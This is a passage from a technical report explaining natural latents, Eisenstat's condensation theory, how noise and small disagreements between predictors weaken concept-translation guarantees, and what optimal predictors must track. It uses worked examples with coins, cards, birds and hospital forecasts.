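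For this reason Wentworth and Lorell describe natural latents as the only latents that guarantee translation. But the proof of the main theorem doesn't use mediation for Alice's latent, the requirement that it explain the dependence between the observables, and the converse derives only redundancy. Without that requirement, redundancy alone would be necessary and sufficient. For example, the colour of the cards is not a natural latent, but Bob can always work it out.

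The converse still allows translation in particular cases. If Alice's latent is the first card and Bob happens to use both cards, he can compute hers. But she couldn't have known this in advance, because he might have used only the second card, and then he couldn't have computed her latent.

A natural latent contains no more information than any other mediator and no less than any other redundant latent. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this could explain why different minds arrive at the same concepts. Their intuition is that an optimised system benefits from using the smallest mediator when it has to predict one thing from another through a narrow channel, and from tracking redundant information when it has to cope with missing inputs. The theorems do not show that training produces natural latents.

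### When a natural latent exists

If Λ is natural, redundancy requires f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1, so the observables obey an exact constraint. In the card example, the suits must match. Mediation then requires the observables to be independent given their shared value. Conversely, if two observables obey such a constraint and are independent given their shared value, that value is a natural latent.

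Most pairs of related quantities do not meet this standard exactly. Height and weight are correlated, but a person's weight does not determine any feature of their height, so the two have no exact natural latent.

Temperature is an approximate natural latent for a gas at equilibrium in a sealed container, when the observables are the detailed states of two regions some distance apart, each containing a great many molecules. It is approximately redundant because either region alone gives a very precise estimate of it. Molecular motion is chaotic, so once the temperature is known, the exact positions and speeds in one region give almost no information about those in the other. Someone might predict both regions with no idea of temperature, but if their latent explained why the regions were related, temperature could still be calculated from it.

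Observables can also be separated in time. If a fly is loose in one of two closed rooms, its position now and its position in an hour both show which room it is in. Where it starts within the room has almost no effect on where it is an hour later. The room is therefore an approximate natural latent for the two positions. Wentworth and Lorell describe the general case as a system in which some features almost never change over a given period, while the rest are thoroughly mixed.

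### A worked example with coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times and records the median, which is heads if at least half of the flips were heads. She then flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches are the observables, the bias is the mediator, and the median of the first batch is the redundant latent.

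The flips are independent once the bias is known, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own median, but the second only lets us estimate it. If the second batch has 900 heads, the first almost certainly had a majority of heads, but if the second has 503, the first could easily have had a majority of tails. Averaged over all possible results, the remaining uncertainty about the first batch's median is 0.058 bits.

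A rough check gives a similar figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which is true of about 6% of the possible biases. In those cases the uncertainty is roughly 1 bit, so the average over all biases is about 0.06 bits.

The theorem then implies that the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. One of the two redundancy errors is zero, so counting them separately halves this bound. The true value, calculated directly, is about 0.04 bits, so the general bound is about three times too large here.

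The median is a redundant latent that is not natural. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, because each gives a good estimate of the bias, but the median accounts for only about 0.94 of those bits. An agent whose latent was the bias could work out Carol's median, but Carol could not recover the bias from her median.

The same calculation explains why translation failed in the two-toss example from the start of this report. Alice's latent is which of her two biased coins she has. It mediates between the tosses, but it is far from redundant, because a single toss leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. Bob's latent is whether the second toss copied the first. It does not even mediate, because once he knows it, each toss determines the other.

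If each observable is instead a batch of nine tosses, either batch identifies Alice's coin almost perfectly, with an average uncertainty of about 0.005 bits. Any agent who made the same predictions about the two batches, using a latent that mediated between them, could work out which coin she had to within about 0.01 bits. Grouping the tosses therefore provides a strong guarantee that was missing without it. Wentworth and Lorell generally recommend grouping observables because large groups reveal more about a shared latent and because their error bounds get worse as the number of separate observables grows.

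### What the theorem requires

The theorem does not require Alice and Bob to have the same architecture or the same number of latents. Their latents need not be independent of one another, have any particular distribution or represent causes. The theorem also requires no interventions or labels, and the mixing function need not be invertible. Alice and Bob can even both be wrong about the world, as long as they are wrong in the same way about the two observables.

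The theorem guarantees translation in only one direction, and the translating function may be very complicated. If Alice is a doctor and Bob is a network, her concept can be translated into the network's terms. To translate a network's concept into human terms, the network's latent would have to be redundant and the human latent to mediate.

The theorem has three conditions. The two agents must divide the world into the same observables, and the coin example shows how much this can matter. They must also make the same predictions about those observables, since the guarantee can fail if their predictions differ even slightly. Finally, Bob's latent must account for all the dependence between the observables.

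Some neural network designs satisfy the last requirement automatically. Suppose the hospital network reads a patient's Monday chart, stores a summary, and uses only the summary to predict the whole of Tuesday's chart. In the network's model, the summary mediates between the charts, because Monday's chart affects the prediction only through the summary. If a doctor would make the same predictions, and each chart alone shows whether the patient has an infection, the summary must also determine whether the patient has one.

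A network that predicts the whole chart, rather than only whether the patient recovers or deteriorates, therefore can't discard any condition that is visible on both days. This guarantee doesn't cover an infection that first shows on Tuesday, or one that a doctor could diagnose only by comparing the two charts.

Wentworth and Lorell apply the same reasoning to successive scientific theories. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and a new theory fully explains how they are related, any natural latent in the old theory can be computed from the new one. A scientist could therefore check whether a concept is likely to carry over to the next theory without knowing what that theory will be. Temperature would do better on this check than many quantities that are more speculative, since anyone can measure it in separate places and get the same answer.

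### Condensation

A natural latent summarises what one set of observables has in common. But people have many concepts, which apply to different, overlapping parts of the world. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, introduced in a 2025 paper, is about whole systems of latents and when two such systems must correspond.

In an overview titled *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains the idea with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and a clerk answers them using a set of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and the clerk must fetch every notebook that has a matching tag. The only goal is to minimize the total amount of text fetched. If two notebooks repeated the same material on differential equations, the clerk would have to fetch that material twice for a visitor who asked about both subjects.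 Moving it to a separate notebook with both sets of tags means the clerk fetches it only once.

Ordinary compression aims to make the whole collection as short as possible, even if answering one question then requires unpacking everything. Condensation also aims to keep unrelated material apart, so that typical questions require only a small part of the stored information. Demski (2026) calls this property local relevance in *Condensation and Relevance*.

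In the probabilistic version of the theory, the answers are observables and the notebooks are latents. Eisenstat calls the observables "given variables", because they may be concepts that people already hold rather than things they see directly. Each latent has a *scope*, the set of observables it contributes to, and no two latents have the same scope. Every observable must be a function of the latents that contribute to it.

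The *conditioned score* measures how much information a clerk must fetch to answer a question about a given set of observables. It is the sum of the entropies of all the latents that contribute to at least one of those observables. Each latent's entropy is conditional on the latents above it, meaning those that contribute to all the same observables and at least one more. The entropies are conditional because a clerk who fetches a notebook on fluid mechanics will always have the one on differential equations too, so the first notebook need not repeat anything in the second.

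### A clustering example

Suppose the observables are the locations of four birds. Birds 1 and 2 belong to one flock, and birds 3 and 4 to another. Each location has three digits from 0 to 7, giving the region, a cell within the region and a spot within the cell. Both flocks are in the same region, and birds in the same flock are in the same cell. Otherwise, every digit is random. Each digit has 3 bits of entropy, so one bird's location has 9 bits. All four locations together have 21 bits, with 3 for the shared region, 6 for the two flocks' cells and 12 for the four birds' spots.

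Three ways of organising this information score very differently. The first has a latent for the region (contributing to all four birds), one for each flock's cell, and one for each bird's spot. The second stores each bird's full location separately. The third puts everything into a single latent that contributes to all the birds.

| Question | Entropy of the answer | Region, cells and spots | Separate locations | Single latent |
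|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 21 |
| Birds 1 and 2 | 12 | 12 | 18 | 21 |
| Birds 1 and 3 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 21 |
| All four birds | 21 | 21 | 36 | 21 |

Separate storage repeats the information the birds share, and with the single latent the clerk has to fetch irrelevant information. Only the first system lets the clerk answer every question by fetching exactly as much information as the entropy of the answer. Eisenstat calls such a system a *perfect condensation*.

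### When a condensation is perfect

No system's conditioned score can be lower than the entropy of the answer. If the latents needed for a question are listed from the widest scope to the narrowest, their joint entropy is the sum of each latent's entropy given all the earlier ones. The conditioned score conditions each latent only on those above it, all of which come earlier in the list. Conditioning on less can't reduce entropy, so the score is at least the latents' joint entropy. Because the latents determine the answer, their joint entropy is at least that of the answer. A perfect score, equal to the answer's entropy, therefore requires equality in both steps.

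For a perfect score, both of these inequalities must be equalities for every question. This gives the two conditions in Theorem 5.10 of Eisenstat's paper:

- Any one observable determines every latent that contributes to it. A single bird's location reveals its region, its flock's cell and its own spot.
- The latents depend on one another only through the hierarchy of scopes. Given the latents above it, each latent is independent of every other latent that isn't below it.

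The first condition is a form of redundancy and the second a form of mediation. With two observables, they reduce to the conditions for a natural latent. In the card example, the suit contributes to both cards, and each card's rank contributes only to that card. A question about one card requires 2 bits for the suit and 3.7 for the rank, which add up to 5.7 bits, the entropy of a card from a full pack. A question about both requires 2 + 3.7 + 3.7 = 9.4 bits, the entropy of the pair. Both scores are perfect, the first because of redundancy and the second because of mediation.

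### When two condensations correspond

Suppose Alice and Bob both have perfect condensations of the same observables. By Theorem 5.15 of Eisenstat's paper, for any set of observables, the latents that contribute to the whole set in Alice's condensation determine those in Bob's, and vice versa.

One can prove this by using Wentworth and Lorell's theorem repeatedly. Given three observables, let W be Bob's latents that contribute to all three.

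1. Each of the three observables determines W, because Bob's condensation is perfect.
2. Alice's latents that contribute to X₁ determine X₁, so they determine W. Her latents that contribute to X₂ determine it too.
3. In Alice's model, these two groups of latents are independent given the latents they have in common. The common latents therefore mediate between the groups, and W is redundant across them, so the common latents determine W.
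4. Repeating the step with X₃ leaves only Alice's latents that contribute to all three observables. They determine W.

Swapping Alice and Bob gives the other direction. For two observables, the only latent that contributes to both is the natural latent, so the result reduces to the earlier one that natural latents determine each other.

The theorem matches each latent together with all the latents above it, but individual latents need not match. Suppose Alice represents a flock's cell by its digit, while Bob adds the digits of the region and the cell and subtracts 8 if the total is more than 7. If the region is 5 and the cell is 6, Bob's latent is 3. His condensation is also perfect, because anyone who knows the region can recover the cell from his latent. But his latent alone contains no information about Alice's, since every cell is equally likely to give a 3.

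The correspondence is therefore weaker than a match between individual latents, but stronger than a guarantee that each whole set of latents determines the other. It guarantees that Alice can translate Bob's concept of a flock's position using only her own latents for that flock and its region.

### Approximate condensation

Real clusters are less tidy, so suppose that 5% of the birds have strayed into another cell of the same region, with each cell equally likely, and that a bird's own latent now records whether and where it has strayed. One bird's location then leaves 0.43 bits of uncertainty about its flock's cell, so the score for a question about that bird is 0.43 bits above the minimum. The locations of two birds from the same flock leave only about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

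Eisenstat's *objectivity theorem* (Theorem 6.8 of his paper) covers imperfect cases like this. It extends the proof above by replacing single observables with groups. To recover one of Bob's concepts, W, we choose several groups of observables and keep only the Alice latents that contribute to at least one observable in every group. The remaining uncertainty about W depends on how poorly each group determines W and how far Alice's latents depart from the independence used in step 3.

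We can split a flock of four birds into two pairs. Alice's latents that contribute to both pairs are the region and the flock's cell. If Bob also has latents for these, and each pair of birds determines his latents to within 0.12 bits, then Alice's two latents determine them to within 0.24 bits. Using two single birds instead of two pairs would loosen the bound to 0.85 bits, so grouping observables makes a shared concept easier to recover, as it did with the coin.

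We can choose the groups freely, but smaller sets of Alice's latents generally require more groups, and each new group adds to the error. *Research Directions in Condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) therefore looks for conditions that keep the total error small. A system is an *almost perfect condensation* if it has a limited number of latents, if each latent, together with the latents above it, is nearly determined by enough of the observables it contributes to, and if the independence condition nearly holds. It is also *well separated* if the scopes of different latents differ by more than a few observables, with an exception for latents that contribute to only one observable.

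Eisenstat describes three levels of agreement between two almost perfect condensations:

- If both are well separated, the latents correspond one to one, with approximate mutual determination of the kind the objectivity theorem gives.
- If only one is well separated, each of its latents corresponds to a group of latents in the other.
- If neither is, each latent is still approximately determined by a small set of latents in the other.

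Eisenstat's example uses a bag of dice, each with its own unknown bias. Each observable is the sum of two rolls, using a different pair of dice each time. A single observable gives little information about any die, but a large number together reveal every bias. If each die contributes to many observables, and no two dice contribute to nearly the same ones, the biases and some latents for the individual rolls form an almost perfect condensation. Two agents who both condensed these data well would have to approximately agree on how many dice there were and how each was biased, even though neither had ever seen a die rolled alone. Eisenstat calls the example somewhat artificial and lists finding better ones as an open problem.

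Concepts are harder to separate in scenes with structure at every scale. A tree's overall position affects many points in a picture, and a branch affects fewer. If the branch is very small, an observer can work out the tree's position without looking at it, so the two concepts are easy to separate. If the branch is a large part of the tree, the observer may need to see it to estimate the tree's shape, and it is then less clear which information belongs to which concept.

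Eisenstat gives a simpler version of the problem using a random walk, in which each step goes up or down by chance. One system of latents might record the walk's position near the middle, then near the middle of each half, and so on. Another might do the same with slightly different cutting points. Both systems satisfy the independence condition exactly. No latent in one has an exact partner in the other, but each can be estimated from a few of the other system's latents. Eisenstat expects some version of the objectivity theorem to capture this looser agreement, and asks whether it is the best that can be proved.

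### What condensation leaves out

Some data have no perfect condensation. For example, if two fair coins are tossed and a third observable records whether they match, any two of the three observables are independent, so no latent that varies could be a function of both. Each latent in a perfect condensation would therefore contribute to only one observable, and each observable would need 1 bit. Describing all three would take 3 bits, but they contain only 2 bits of information, because any two determine the third. Demski notes that data with this kind of structure, called negative interaction information, can rule out even an approximately perfect condensation. The theorem then doesn't guarantee that two agents' latents correspond, even if both agents organise the data as well as possible.

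Demski also questions the theory as a model of thinking. It measures only the effort of fetching information, not the effort of computing with it. The results depend on visitors asking several questions at once and on the clerk fetching every notebook with a matching tag, and Demski finds these assumptions hard to justify except by the theorems they make possible. If visitors asked only one question at a time and storage were unlimited, the best system would have a separate notebook for each question and no shared concepts.

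A network that encrypted everything it knew about the birds would have a single latent, as in the last column of the table. If that latent mediated between two observables, it would still determine Alice's redundant latents. But the correspondence theorem would not apply, because finding one bird would require decrypting all 21 bits.

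## What noise and small disagreements do to the guarantee

The natural-latent theorem allows small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions. In a discussion of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the guarantee can fail when the predictions agree only approximately.

### The tiny-mixtures counterexample

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows how badly the guarantee can fail. Someone sends a random string of a million bits through a channel. The observables are the string sent, X₁, and the string received, X₂. Alice is almost certain that the channel copies its input perfectly. She assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, to the channel being broken and outputting an unrelated random string. Bob considers the same two possibilities but swaps their probabilities.

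Alice's latent is the string sent. It mediates exactly, and X₁ determines it. X₂ fails to determine it only if the channel is broken, so the redundancy error is about 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000 bits, or a billionth of a bit. Bob's latent is a constant, so it carries no information and either observable trivially determines it. It leaves unexplained only the dependence due to the tiny chance that the channel works, so his mediation error is also about a billionth of a bit.

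Bob's latent leaves all one million bits of Alice's unknown. If Alice and Bob made the same predictions, errors this small would let his latent determine hers to within about two billionths of a bit.

The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in each direction. Alice expects the two strings to match and Bob expects them not to. Each gives the pairs they expect about 2⁵⁰ times the probability that the other does, and the base-2 logarithm of that ratio is about 50. Longer strings widen the gap between the divergence and the difference between the latents. With an n-bit channel and a probability of 1/n² for the rival view, each latent has an error of about 1/n bits and the divergence is about 2 log₂ n bits, but the latents differ by n bits.

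Fifty bits is still a large disagreement, since a single transmission would almost certainly show who was right, but much smaller disagreements also weaken the guarantee. Suppose Bob thinks the channel has a 99% chance of working, which brings the divergence below half a bit in each direction. His latent could be the string if the channel works and a blank if it doesn't. This latent mediates exactly in his model, but it leaves an average of 1% × 1,000,000 = 10,000 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent. The translation succeeds 99% of the time, but there is no limit on how many bits are lost when it fails. Similarly, KL divergence hid differences between neural networks because it gives little weight to rare events.

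### Proposed repairs

One option is to measure closeness differently, but *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* treats giving up KL divergence as a drawback because KL divergence connects the theory to information theory and thermodynamics. Another is to assume that the environment has one true distribution and that both agents look for latents that are approximately natural under it.

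A third option is to choose the latents more carefully. An agent can always build a latent by *resampling*, redrawing each observable from the agent's own distribution given the others. In the channel example, the latent consists of a new X₁ drawn given X₂ and a new X₂ given X₁. Alice almost always redraws the same string, while Bob almost always draws random noise.

The expected KL divergence between two agents' redraws, given the same observations, is at most n times the divergence between their predictions, where n is the number of observables. For any one observable, the total divergence between the predictions equals the divergence on the other observables plus the expected divergence on this one given the others. Neither part can be negative, so the second is at most the total. Summing over all n observables gives the bound. For the channel, the bound is 2 × 50 = 100 bits, which is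 roughly the true value.

The post calls this bound mediocre because of the factor of n. More seriously, the bound does not restore translation. Alice's resampled latent still carries about a million bits of information on the observables, while Bob's carries almost none. Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent would imply about the two strings, but they disagree about which values to expect.

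*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* starts instead from the question of what makes the redness of a marker and the redness of a car the same concept. Suppose an agent's predictions are a weighted average of several hypotheses, and a fixed rule generates the latent from the observables. If the latent stays natural whatever the weights, it must be natural under each hypothesis, since that hypothesis could have all the weight. A less trivial version requires only that small changes in the weights leave the errors unchanged. An error of ε under the mixture is then at most ε/α under a hypothesis with weight α. This bound is weak for a hypothesis that the agent considers very unlikely. With an error of a billionth of a bit and a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰, it is about a million bits.

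Alice's original latent fails this test because its error grows by 10,000 bits for every percentage point of weight that moves to the broken channel. Bob's constant also fails, because its error grows as weight moves to the working channel. A latent that equals the string if the two ends match, and is blank otherwise, does much better. It is exactly natural if the channel works and almost exactly natural if it is broken. For weights in between, the main error is uncertainty about whether the channel worked, which is never more than 1 bit. At Alice's and Bob's own weights, the error is far below a billionth of a bit. They could therefore share this concept, although Bob would expect it to be blank almost every time.

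Some commenters questioned whether the problem shown by the counterexample needs fixing. One gave the example of two competing theories for predicting brain activity. A short paper describing a decisive experiment might contain very little information compared with the brain, yet researchers who read it should change their concepts. Another point was that an agent who took two incompatible hypotheses seriously would probably keep a separate latent for each, as people do, rather than derive one latent from the average.

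These are good reasons to expect sensitivity in cases like the channel, where Alice and Bob disagree about whether there is anything to share. But they also mean that we can't infer from a small KL divergence that two agents have the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell say that another version of their theory still holds when agents agree only approximately. It uses Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which is based on the lengths of computer programs rather than on each agent's own probabilities.

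### What two noisy observables have in common

Even if Alice and Bob agree perfectly, noise in the observables can prevent an exact natural latent from existing. Two measures from the 1970s show why. Information theorists introduced them as different ways to define what two variables share (Karakasis and Saad, 2026, *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*).

*Gács–Körner common information* (1973) is the entropy of the largest quantity that can be computed with certainty from either observable alone. *Wyner's common information* (1975) is the least information that a latent can carry about the observables while making them independent. In the terms used here, the first measures the largest redundant latent and the second measures the smallest mediator.

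Mutual information is at least as large as Gács–Körner common information, because anything that each observable determines on its own is part of the information they share. It is no larger than Wyner's common information, because all the shared information must pass through a mediator.

An exact natural latent exists if and only if the two measures are equal. A natural latent is redundant, so its entropy is at most the Gács–Körner value. It also mediates, so its entropy is at least Wyner's value. Wyner's value is never smaller than the Gács–Körner value, so the two must be equal. Conversely, if they are equal, the largest redundant latent accounts for all the mutual information between the observables. The observables are then independent given that latent, so it also mediates. For two cards of the same suit from separate packs, both measures are 2 bits, the entropy of the suit.

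A small amount of noise makes the measures differ. Let X₁ be a fair bit and X₂ a copy of it that noise sometimes replaces with a new random bit.

| Chance of replacement | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1% | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.714 | 0.942 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |

At 1% noise, the two bits still share almost all their information, but the Gács–Körner value drops to zero. A redundant latent must satisfy f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) every time. Noise makes all four combinations of bits possible, so f₁(0) and f₁(1) must both equal f₂(0) and f₂(1), which makes the latent a constant. Yu and Tan (2022), in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, note that Gács–Körner common information is zero for most non-degenerate pairs of variables.

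This rules out exact natural latents in most noisy settings, but very good approximate ones can still exist, so the practical question is how small their errors can be. The two batches of nine tosses in the previous section have a Gács–Körner value of zero because every combination of results is possible, yet either batch identifies Alice's coin to within about 0.005 bits.

### The sum rule

We can calculate this if we measure the redundancy errors by how much each observable adds about the latent once we know the other, which is I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂). If these errors and the mediation error are small, the latent is an approximate *stochastic* natural latent. A *deterministic* one must meet the stricter condition from the previous section, that H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are small. The stochastic measure doesn't count randomness in the latent that remains when both observables are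 known.

The total information that a latent carries about both observables is what X₂ reveals plus what X₁ adds, so

I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(Λ; X₂).

We can also split the information that X₂ shares with the latent and X₁ together in two ways, starting from either one. Equating the two gives

I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) = I(Λ; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) − I(X₁; X₂).

Adding these equations cancels I(Λ; X₂):

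I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ).

The two redundancy errors add up to the latent's information about the observables, minus the mutual information between the observables, plus the mediation error. This holds for any latent and any pair of observables with finite mutual information. If mediation is exact, the smallest possible sum of the redundancy errors is Wyner's common information minus the mutual information.

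For example, suppose X₂ is X₁ flipped with probability 0.1, as in the last row of the table. The smallest total redundancy error for an exact mediator is 0.873 − 0.531 = 0.342 bits. A hidden fair bit achieves this, with X₁ and X₂ as noisy copies of it. Each copy is wrong with probability 0.053, so they differ 10% of the time. By symmetry, each redundancy error is 0.171 bits. A constant latent has no redundancy error but leaves all 0.531 bits of mutual information unexplained.

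### The Gaussian trade-off

For most distributions, nobody has a formula for the best trade-off between how well a latent explains the dependence between observables and how well it can be recovered from each one. Jointly Gaussian pairs, such as height and weight in the earlier example, are an exception. *Introduction*, the opening post of a 2026 series on Gaussian natural latents, recommends this case because it has exact formulas, but acknowledges that the world is not even approximately Gaussian.

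If the correlation ρ is between 0 and 1, the mutual information is ½ log₂(1/(1 − ρ²)) and Wyner's common information is ½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)). Their difference is log₂(1 + ρ). When the best exact mediator treats both observables alike, each redundancy error is therefore ½ log₂(1 + ρ), which approaches half a bit as ρ approaches 1.

This limit is counterintuitive because making the observables more alike increases the error. But if they are identical, the error is zero, since either one can serve as the latent. To see where the half bit comes from, suppose Alice and Bob each see a long run of tosses of the same coin, whose bias is unknown. Seeing Bob's run as well as her own doubles Alice's data. This halves the variance of her estimate of the bias, which gives her another half bit of information about it, however long the runs are.

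An error of half a bit also matters less when the latent contains more information. At a correlation of 0.9999, the best exact mediator contains about 7.1 bits about the observables, and each redundancy error is about half a bit, or 7% of that. At a correlation of 0.8, the mediator contains 1.58 bits and each error is 0.42 bits, or 27%.

Accepting some mediation error reduces the redundancy errors. Sula and Gastpar (2019), in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case*, found the least information that a latent must carry when it may leave up to m bits of dependence unexplained. They also proved that no non-Gaussian latent does better. Let α = √(1 − 2⁻²ᵐ), which is the correlation that corresponds to m bits of mutual information. Putting their formula into the sum rule shows that the two redundancy errors must average at least

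½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 + α)).

A symmetric Gaussian latent reaches this minimum, with both errors equal. The table gives the results for a correlation of 0.8, where the observables share 0.737 bits.

| Mediation error allowed | Information in the latent | Each redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.585 bits | 0.424 bits |
| 0.05 | 1.203 | 0.258 |
| 0.159 | 0.896 | 0.159 |
| 0.2 | 0.808 | 0.135 |
| 0.737 | 0 | 0 |

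The first small allowance helps most. Leaving 0.05 bits unexplained, about 7% of the shared information, reduces the redundancy errors by 39%. The third row balances the two kinds of error, so no latent can keep all three errors below about 0.159 bits. This minimum rises to about 0.21 bits as the correlation approaches 1.

Real concepts usually summarise several features at once. If the features come in independent Gaussian pairs, Sula and Gastpar's solution reduces the strong correlations to one common level and leaves any correlation already below that level unchanged. Suppose three features have correlations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and we allow about 0.44 bits of mediation error. The best latent then contains enough information about the first two to reduce their remaining correlations to 0.5, and nothing about the third. As the observables become less alike, or as we tolerate more error,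 the latent loses whole features one at a time. *Introduction* suggests that shared concepts lose detail in the same way when observers move further apart.

### Stochastic and deterministic latents

These trade-off results all concern stochastic latents. The translation guarantee is weaker for such latents because they can contain private randomness. In the flipped-bit example, X₂ adds only 0.171 bits of information about the hidden bit once X₁ is known, but X₁ alone leaves 0.298 bits of uncertainty about it.

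In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a comparably good deterministic one does. This is easy to show when the errors are zero, because the observations then fall into separate blocks, like the four suits in a deck of cards, and the block label is a deterministic natural latent.

The approximate case was much harder. In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published a proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". They believed that moving to a deterministic latent would multiply the error by at most nine. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (Harwood and Gillen, 2026) reports that Harwood and Gillen, with Lorell's help, found a step in the proof that could increase the error without limit. Wentworth and Lorell couldn't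 repair it. Harwood and Gillen still thought the conjecture was true, because in their searches over observables with two or three possible values, the best deterministic latent's total error was never more than about 1.82 times the best stochastic one's.

A year after the original proof, Lorell (2026) settled the question in *Redux* with a new proof, developed with language models and checked by the proof assistant Lean. For any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error of at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. The total is the sum of the mediation error and the two redundancy errors. Others soon reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96, and proved that it can't be less than 1.948. Another Lean proof extends the result to any number of observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

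The proof has to add the errors together, because a deterministic latent can sometimes match a stochastic one on mediation only by having a much larger redundancy error. Claude Opus 5, an AI model, gave a counterexample using the flipped bit. In it, a stochastic latent reveals X₁ with a probability of 1% and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 0.526 bits and its total redundancy error is 0.005 bits. A constant latent doesn't match it on mediation, because its error is slightly larger, at 0.531 bits. Any other deterministic latent has a total redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, 100 times as much as the stochastic latent's. Making the stochastic latent reveal X₁ less often increases this ratio without limit.

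The theorem lets Alice replace a good stochastic latent with a deterministic one that Bob's mediator must determine, provided that he makes the same predictions. The constant in the current bound, 96, is too large for this to help in most noisy cases. In the flipped-bit example, the hidden bit has a total error of 0.342 bits, so the bound for its replacement is 96 × 0.342 ≈ 33 bits, although the two observables contain less than 2 bits between them. To guarantee a translation to within 1 bit, the stochastic latent's errors must total no more than about 0.01 bits. If the true constant is close to 2, as the numerical searches suggest, a total of half a bit would be enough.

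## When one predictor is strictly better than the other

The theorems so far mostly compare predictors that agree exactly or nearly. A network that forecasts better than a doctor disagrees with the doctor. Its advantage affects translation from its concepts into the doctor's differently from translation in the other direction.

Suppose half of all patients have an infection, and half have a pattern in their blood tests that doctors have no name for. The two are independent, and a patient's chance of deteriorating overnight depends on both.

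| | Without the pattern | With the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| No infection | 10% | 30% |
| Infection | 70% | 90% |

The doctor tracks only infection and forecasts a risk of 20% or 80%. The network tracks both infection and the pattern. A forecaster's *loss* is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so someone who always says 50% has a loss of 1 bit per patient. The doctor's loss is 0.722 bits and the network's is 0.675.

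The doctor's concept translates perfectly into the network's terms, because the network's state includes whether the patient has an infection. The pattern can't be translated into the doctor's terms at all. It is independent of infection, so the doctor's state leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty about it, even though knowing the pattern improves prediction by only 0.047 bits. If the pattern moved each risk by one percentage point either side of 20% or 80%, instead of ten, the gain would shrink to about 0.0005 bits, but the doctor's uncertainty about the pattern would still be 1 bit.

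The doctor's state leaves at least as many bits of the network's state undetermined as the network gains in its forecasts. If the doctor's state fully determined the network's, the doctor could calculate it and make the same forecasts. This assumes that the doctor makes the best use of what they track. A doctor who knew about both infection and the pattern but forecast 50% for everyone would do much worse than the network without lacking any of its concepts.

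### What every optimal predictor must track

A lower loss is not enough to establish that the network tracks infection, so translating human concepts into the model's needs a separate argument. That argument usually starts from a *sufficient statistic*, a summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. For a coin with an unknown bias, the numbers of heads and tails so far are sufficient, because the order of the tosses doesn't help predict later ones.

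Computational mechanics, a theory physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, identifies the smallest such summary. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) puts two pasts in the same *causal state* if they imply the same probabilities for every possible future.

For example, *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a source that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit (0 or 1). An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the next digit is random and the one after it is 0. An observer who sees "10" can't tell whether the 0 was the random digit or the start of a new cycle. Both give the next digit a 50% chance of being 0, but the chance that the digit after it is 0 is 100% after "01" and 25% after "10". Someone predicting the whole sequence would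 therefore have to distinguish two pasts that someone predicting only the next digit could treat alike.

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that any state that predicts the whole future optimally must determine the causal state. Suppose a predictor used one state for pasts that belong to two causal states. Its forecast would be a blend of two different distributions, and a blend is always more uncertain than its parts are on average. When the doctor blends risks of 10% and 30% into 20%, for example, the loss rises from 0.675 bits to 0.722. An optimal predictor can't have this extra loss, so each of its states must lie within a single causal state.

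The causal states therefore have the lowest entropy of any optimal summary, and any other optimal summary with the same entropy matches them one to one. The proofs assume that observations are discrete, that the statistics of the process do not change over time, and that predictions are based only on the process's past.

It follows that when a human concept is a function of the past, every optimal predictor's state determines it if and only if pasts that differ in the concept always imply different futures. The "only if" holds because the causal state is itself an optimal summary, and it merges all pasts that imply the same future.

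A concept can be useful and still fail the test. Suppose the risk of deterioration is 20% for patients with neither the infection nor the pattern, 50% for patients with one of them, and 80% for patients with both. If half the patients have the pattern, whether or not they have the infection, a doctor who knows only about the infection can forecast a risk of 65% for patients who have it and 35% for those who don't. But an optimal predictor of deterioration needs only to count how many of the two are present, and that count doesn't distinguish patients with only the infection from patients with only the pattern. Requiring more predictions can preserve more concepts. If the predictor also had to forecast how patients respond to antibiotics, it would have to distinguish these two groups, because they would respond differently.

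### Human concepts that a better predictor can drop

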